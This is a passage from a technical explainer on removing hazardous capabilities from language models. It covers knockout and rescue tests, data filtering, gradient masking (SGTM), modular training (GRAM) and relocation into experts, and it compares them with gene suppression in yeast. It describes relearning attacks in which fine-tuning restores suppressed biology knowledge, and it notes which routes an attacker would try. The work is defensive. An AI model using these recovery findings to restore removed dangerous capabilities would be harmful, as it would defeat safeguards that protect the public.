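The final score is an average across layers, with more weight on those that hold more of the knowledge. Lee and colleagues tested it on models that had seen half of the removed data. These models should score near 0.5, and they scored between 0.46 and 0.50. Lee and colleagues also compared how well 20 measures separated models that had seen the data from models that had not. Given one random model of each kind, their measure ranked the two correctly 97% of the time, compared with 72% for a common measure of overlap in wording.

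All of this evidence comes from small models and data about invented authors. If a model learned the knowledge in ordinary training, producing a version never trained on that knowledge requires repeating the original training on filtered data, which few developers can afford for a large network.

### Putting the component back

Geneticists use a rescue experiment to check whether a missing gene caused a defect. They give the altered cells a working copy of the gene. If the function returns, the defect came from the loss of that gene rather than from an accidental second mutation or a cut in the wrong place.

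Restoring the changed parts of a network one at a time is more informative than restoring them all at once, which always gives back the original model. Sharma and Trivedi (2026) did this in *Representational Inertia* with the RMU version of Zephyr-7B, which differs from the original in three neighbouring blocks.

| Version of the model | WMDP-Bio |
|---|---|
| Original | 65% |
| RMU, all three blocks altered | 30% |
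| RMU with the original first block restored | 63% |
| RMU with the original second block restored | 62% |
| RMU with the original third block restored | 47% |
| Original with any one altered block inserted | 64–66% |

The suppression depended on all three altered blocks, and restoring either of the first two undid nearly all of it. Most of the network kept its ability to answer the questions. Two backup components would produce a similar pattern, because either one can restore the function on its own. Another method, SimNPO, spread its changes over roughly eight to ten blocks, so restoring a single block recovered much less of the ability. *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) describes similar experiments that restore original activations or weights layer by layer.

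A rescue can mislead if the restored part supplies the answer itself. Sharma and Trivedi tested for this in a related experiment, copying activations instead of weights. They gave the original model the same question with its options in a different order, then copied its activations into the edited model. The edited model mostly chose the letter that was correct for the reordered question, so the answer had come from the original model. They then changed the edited model's activations using only information from that model itself. This raised the RMU model's accuracy from 31% to 49%, while random changes of the same size had no effect. The model had therefore kept some of the knowledge, though this test recovered only part of it.

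### Cells that survive without an essential gene

Cells can sometimes survive without a gene they normally need because a change elsewhere in the genome, called a suppressor mutation, makes up for the loss. van Leeuwen, Pons and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic analysis of bypass suppression of essential genes*, searched for such mutations in yeast. They deleted one essential gene from each strain and kept the cells alive with a heat-sensitive copy on a separate ring of DNA. They then warmed 100 to 150 million cells of each strain until the copy hardly worked, collected the cells that still grew well, and removed the copy.

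For 124 of the 728 essential genes tested, or 17%, some cells survived without the gene. Testing more cells under the same conditions would probably have added few genes. *Systematic analysis reveals the prevalence and principles of bypassable gene essentiality* also reports that this "hidden dispensability" is surprisingly common.

About two thirds of the suppressor mutations affected a gene with a function related to that of the lost gene. For example, yeast can survive without NTF2 if it has an extra copy of GSP1, which works with NTF2 to move molecules into and out of the cell nucleus. Genes whose loss a mutation could offset were more likely to have paralogs. Cells rarely survived losing genes for basic machinery such as protein production.

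Retraining a network, like mutation and selection in organisms, can strengthen a weak backup or build a new route. In OLMo-1B, for example, a small trained patch made up for a deleted super weight. If a capability returns after retraining, the network may have had enough related machinery to replace the deleted components, so the return doesn't prove that they were the wrong ones.

### What each outcome allows a developer to conclude

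The result for the edited model means little without the result for a comparable model that never had the capability.

| Edited model after retraining | Never-trained model after the same retraining | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers quickly | Stays near guessing | The edited network kept much of the capability |
| Recovers quickly | Learns just as quickly | The retraining can teach the capability, so the test can't show whether any of it was left |
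| Stays near guessing | Stays near guessing | This test found nothing left, but another format or method might |
| Stays near guessing and writes badly | Learns normally | The network may be too damaged for the test to work |

The second outcome still matters for safety. If general knowledge and a few examples are enough to build the capability, even complete deletion of components gives little protection. The third is the best result available, but it is not proof. Deeb and Roger point out that a method could hide each fact in a different part of the network, so recovering some facts would not bring back the others.

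The first outcome is the usual one for methods applied after training, including the pruning of harmful answers, which training on 30 examples partly reversed. It doesn't show where the capability survived. The developer may have missed some specific components or their backups, or shared components may hold part of the knowledge. The developer could try to find out by repeating the knockout screen on the retrained model, though this is so far only a proposal. If some knockouts remove the recovered capability and damage little else, the developer can add those components to the set being removed and test again.

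If every knockout that removes the capability also damages most other tasks, the shared components may be storing the knowledge or only reading it out. *TULIP* (2026) copied the internal state of a model that knew a fact into a model that had never learned it. When the state was copied beyond a certain layer, which varied with the input, the second model produced the fact as well as the first. Those later layers are general-purpose, so a removal should leave them alone. The knowledge must then lie in earlier layers, perhaps spread over too many components for single knockouts to detect. Knocking out groups of components might still find it. If that also fails to separate the capability from the rest, the developer has to edit inside the shared components or train the network differently from the start.

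## Training a model so that a capability can be removed cleanly

A developer who controls training can decide in advance where the network will store a capability. The developer then knows which weights are specific to that capability and can delete them without a search. The *LACUNA* test used this idea to plant details about invented people in known weights, and the methods below apply it to whole subjects such as biology. The obvious alternative is to leave the dangerous text out of the training data.

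### Filtering the training data

To test this, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). Their strictest filter discarded the 8–9% of documents that contained at least two terms from a list of hazardous biology vocabulary. Filtering took less than 1% of the training compute and did not measurably reduce performance on unrelated subjects.

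The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology text. This was more than ten times as much retraining as the best methods applied after training could resist, and far longer than the relearning tests that undid most unlearning methods.

The filtered models still did well on hazardous questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Adding a defence that scrambles the model's activations on hazardous text prevented this until the team also fine-tuned the model. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity.

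Discarding a whole document because of a few dangerous sentences wastes the rest of it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered single tokens instead, trying to keep medicine out of a model while preserving biology. If $z_t$ is 1 for a medical token and 0 for any other, the training loss becomes

$$L = \sum_t (1 - z_t)\,\ell_t$$

where $\ell_t$ is the loss on token $t$. The model still reads the medical tokens as context but never practises predicting them. A stricter version also replaces them with a placeholder. With that version, a model with 1.8 billion parameters predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model would after one seven-thousandth of the training compute. Filtering whole documents set the model back only to about one thirtieth. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams and showed no noticeable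 loss on other subjects, including biology.

The weak point of filtering is the labels, because the model still learns from anything the filter misses and can't learn from harmless material it wrongly removes. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Data Filtering* that the hazardous biology classifier from *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of its targets only by flagging so much else that 56% of what it flags is harmless.

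### Gradient routing, step by step

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed keeping the target text in the training data and controlling which weights learn from it. In ordinary training, each example produces a gradient for every weight, and each weight moves a small step against its gradient. Gradient routing sets some of those gradients to zero, depending on the example's label.

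Shilov and colleagues call their version selective gradient masking, or SGTM. It works as follows:

1. Reserve a small part of every layer for the target capability. In their main experiment this was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons.
2. Sort the training text into known target text, known harmless text and unlabelled text, which is everything else.
3. Train on all of it, following the rules in the table.
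4. Set the reserved weights to zero.

| Training text | Is the reserved part switched on? | Does the reserved part learn? | Does the rest learn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known target | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unlabelled | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Known harmless | No | No | Yes |

The step in the last row trains the rest of the network to work alone. An early experiment by Cloud and colleagues omitted this step. They trained a model with 0.7 billion parameters and let 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "RNA", update only a reserved group of neurons in the first eight MLP blocks. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the deletion alone was not specific to hazardous biology. The team then repaired the model with 32 steps of training on web text and retrained it on two hazardous passages. Afterward, the loss was above its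 original value by 0.18 on hazardous biology text but by only 0.03 on web text.

SGTM also masks gradients at a different point. Cloud and colleagues blocked them at the activations, which also cuts off the training signal to earlier layers. SGTM calculates all the gradients normally, then discards those of the protected weights. When Shilov and colleagues applied the older version to a model trained on Wikipedia, the model ended at about the point that a model trained on filtered data had reached after a fifth of its training.

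The difference from filtering comes down to one factor. Let $\theta_T$ be the reserved weights, $\theta_R$ all the others, $\eta$ the step size, and $z$ a label that is 1 for known target text and 0 otherwise. Leaving aside the special rule for harmless text, filtering updates the weights by

$$\theta_R \leftarrow \theta_R - \eta(1-z)\nabla_{\theta_R}L, \qquad \theta_T \leftarrow \theta_T - \eta(1-z)\nabla_{\theta_T}L$$

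and gradient masking updates them by

$$\theta_R \leftarrow \theta_R - \eta(1-z)\nabla_{\theta_R}L, \qquad \theta_T \leftarrow \theta_T - \eta\nabla_{\theta_T}L$$

The two rules differ only in how they treat the reserved weights, which the developer later deletes. If the labels are perfect, target text never changes the other weights under either rule, so masking removes no more than filtering does. Masking has an advantage when some of the target text is unlabeled.

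### Why unlabelled text ends up in the reserved part

Target text without a label has $z = 0$, so both rules let it update the whole network. But with masking, most of what the model learns from this text still goes into the reserved part, an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Labelled text first teaches the reserved part to predict the subject. Since the reserved part is also active on unlabelled text, it already predicts much of that text correctly and leaves little error for the other weights to reduce.

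The gradient for the other weights shows why:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_R} = \sum_v (p_v - y_v)\,\frac{\partial s_v}{\partial \theta_R}$$

Here $s_v$ is the model's score for token $v$, $p_v$ is the probability it gives that token, and $y_v$ is 1 for the token that comes next and 0 for the rest. Suppose the next word is "virus". If the network without the reserved part gives it a probability of 30%, the error on that word is 0.7. If the reserved part raises the probability to 90%, the error falls to 0.1, and the gradient reaching the other weights is about a seventh as large, all else being equal.

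Absorption also works across related words. Cloud and colleagues trained a model in which the word "California" could be learned only through one entry of the residual stream in the middle layers. After training, that entry was closely aligned with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the team had not routed any of these words. Absorption depends on keeping the reserved part switched on for unlabelled text. A competing design that processed unlabelled text without it worked only when every target example had a label.

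To measure how much still reaches the other weights, Shilov and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish and removed the Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled, about 144 million tokens. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens:

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.007$$

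Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because the model learns everything the filter misses. The training method's leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

This was a favourable test. The labels went missing at random, whereas a real classifier is likely to miss the documents that least resemble its examples. Spanish is also easier to tell from English than hazardous biology is from ordinary biology.

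### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

Shilov and colleagues then trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology, a subject that made up 3.7% of the text. The labels were imperfect, since an article labeled as medicine may contain a lot of biology. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which discards biology articles, and a strict one, which also discards articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

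The table shows each model's loss as a compute penalty. A penalty of 38% means an ordinary model reaches the same loss with 38% less training. A good removal produces a high penalty on biology and low penalties elsewhere.

| Subject | SGTM | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| Culture, geography, history | 5% | −10% | −15% |

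SGTM removed the most biology knowledge. Its lead over the weak filter is larger than it looks, because an ordinary model reaches the weakly filtered model's level in biology after 5% of its training and the SGTM model's level after only 1%. But SGTM also damaged neighbouring subjects considerably more than the weak filter did. The filtered models have negative penalties on general subjects because they used the training time saved on biology to train on other articles.

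In the relearning test, a copy of the ordinary model edited with RMU recovered its original performance on biology text after 50 steps. The weakly filtered model took 325 steps to reach that level, and the SGTM and strictly filtered models took 350, or about 92 million tokens of biology. That is roughly two thirds of the biology in the original training data, so the SGTM model had to relearn much of the subject almost from scratch. Among models that started with equal general ability, the SGTM model took about as long as the weakly filtered one.

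Some developers may want to keep the full model for vetted researchers and publish only the reduced one. The standard version of SGTM does not suit this, because so few weights learn from labelled biology text that even the full model has a penalty of 85% on biology. Letting biology text update some of the other weights reduced the full model's penalty to 30%, but it also reduced the penalty after deletion from 99% to 88%.

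### Several removable modules in one model

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, designed a system for serving different users different versions of one model. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds several small modules to each MLP block, one for each sensitive subject:

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

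$E_1$ is the main block, which is always on ($m_1 = 1$). Each of the other $E_i$ is a module that the developer switches on or off by setting $m_i$ to 1 or 0. The label of the training text determines which module runs, so the modules need no router, unlike the experts in a mixture-of-experts layer.

In the main experiment, a model with 800 million parameters had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Text on one of these subjects always updated that subject's module, and updated the rest of the network half the time. This mixing was deliberate, so that the main block could learn what the subject has in common with everything else. During a fifth of the training on general text, a randomly chosen module was also on, which trained the main block to work with or without that module.

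One training run with four modules gives 16 possible combinations, whereas filtering needs a new run for each. With complete labels, GRAM matched five separately filtered models using a fifth of their total training compute. A simpler method, training the main model on general text, freezing it, and then training a small add-on for each subject, did equally well. But unlike the GRAM modules, these add-ons interfered with one another when several were on at once.

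GRAM worked much better than filtering or the add-ons when half the labels were missing. With the modules for the forgotten subjects off, it predicted text on those subjects as well as an ordinary model after 60% of its training, compared with 85% for both filtering and the add-ons. However, a model at 60% has already learned a lot about those subjects.

Roland and colleagues also trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size, and larger models fell further behind on removed subjects. This is probably because small models mostly learn general language, which they can pick up from any text, while larger ones learn more subject-specific knowledge.

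### Moving knowledge out of an existing model

All these methods require training from scratch. The procedure that Jin and colleagues used on the Qwen model, published in October 2026, starts from a finished model instead. To choose the starting point for the new experts, it compares how often the router picks each original expert $i$ for hazardous text and for general text:

$$\Delta_i = f_i^{\text{hazardous}} - f_i^{\text{general}}$$

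In each layer, the procedure copies the eight experts with the largest difference and weakens the originals to between 30% and 70% of their strength. Hazardous text then updates only the copies, while general text is processed without the copies and updates only the original experts. Extra terms in the loss train the router to send hazardous text to the copies and keep general text away from them.

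Jin and colleagues tried this on three models, for biology and for cybersecurity. Deleting the new experts lowered WMDP scores by 9.5 to 48.4 points, while the median change on general tests was 0.6 points. These figures compare the model with and without the new experts after a cleanup with RMU had already altered the remaining ones. Before the cleanup, deletion lowered WMDP scores by only 1.5 to 18.9 points. The biology scores for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B show how the two steps interact:

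| | New experts kept | New experts deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Before cleanup | 81.8% | 62.9% |
| After cleanup | 80.8% | 32.4% |

Deletion alone causes a drop of 18.9 points and cleanup alone a drop of 1.0, but together they cause a drop of 49.4. That is 29.5 points more than the sum of the separate drops, as expected if the original experts and their copies can compensate for each other's removal.

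The median of 0.6 points also excludes the accuracy lost in moving the knowledge and in the cleanup. Compared with the original models, accuracy on the MMLU subjects closest to the target fell by 15 to 23 points.

Applying the same cleanup to the original Qwen model, without any new experts, lowered its biology score to 41.6% and its MMLU score by less than one point. Relocation therefore mainly adds resistance to later training. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions that excluded the life sciences.

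| Route for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | WMDP-Bio before fine-tuning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanup only | 41.6% | 78.8% |
| New experts deleted, then fine-tuning | 32.4% | 63.0% |
| Fine-tuning with the new experts in place, then deletion | 32.4% | 42.8% |

The third route gives the best result because the router keeps sending related text to the new experts, so removing them also removes most of what the model learns from that text. Only the developer can use this route. Anyone who downloads the reduced model has to fine-tune it without those experts, so 63.0% is probably a better indication of what happens after release.

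### What stays shared

No training method can separate what the target capability and the retained ones both need, because the model keeps learning it from the retained text. Some of what they share is general language. When Roland and colleagues filtered whole topics out of a collection of children's stories, models trained on the rest still predicted stories on those topics as well as an ordinary model that had completed 78% of its training. Most of that ability is grammar and common vocabulary, which nobody would want to remove.

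Knowledge that hazardous biology shares with ordinary biology is a harder problem. Cloud and colleagues note that a model trained without text on bioweapons might still work out enough about them from general biology, while a filter broad enough to prevent this could make the model useless for biology. They think gradient routing may achieve a better compromise but don't expect it to avoid the conflict. The Wikipedia results show a similar dependence between subjects. The weak filter discarded no articles filed under medicine, chemistry or environment, yet the model became 7% less efficient at learning those subjects, presumably because biology articles help to explain them.

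Shilov and colleagues expect that a model reduced with SGTM, like a filtered one, could still use dangerous information in its prompt.

### The cost of deciding in advance

Filtering, SGTM and GRAM all require the developer to name the capability before training begins. If a new danger becomes apparent later, the developer has to train again or use methods for finished models. Relocation takes much less training, about 270 million extra tokens for biology in the Qwen model, but it requires a model with experts, and its results depend on the cleanup.

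Roland and colleagues do not know whether later training a GRAM model to follow instructions would weaken the separation between its modules. The evidence for filtering is more encouraging. Rathi and Radford found that models trained on token-filtered data learned to refuse medical questions better than an ordinary model did, although one might expect a model that knows no medicine to have trouble recognising such questions.

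It is hard to rank the methods by how well a removal lasts, because the studies used very different relearning tests.

| Method | Largest model (parameters) | Text used to bring the capability back |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 6.9 billion | About 300 million tokens of hazardous biology |
| SGTM | 254 million | About 92 million tokens of biology, mixed with as much other text |
| GRAM | 5 billion | About 0.5 million tokens per removed subject |
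| Relocation into new experts | 35 billion | 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions |

Filtering has passed the hardest of these tests. Relocation has worked on the largest models, but Jin and colleagues did not retrain those models on hazardous text, which an attacker would try first.
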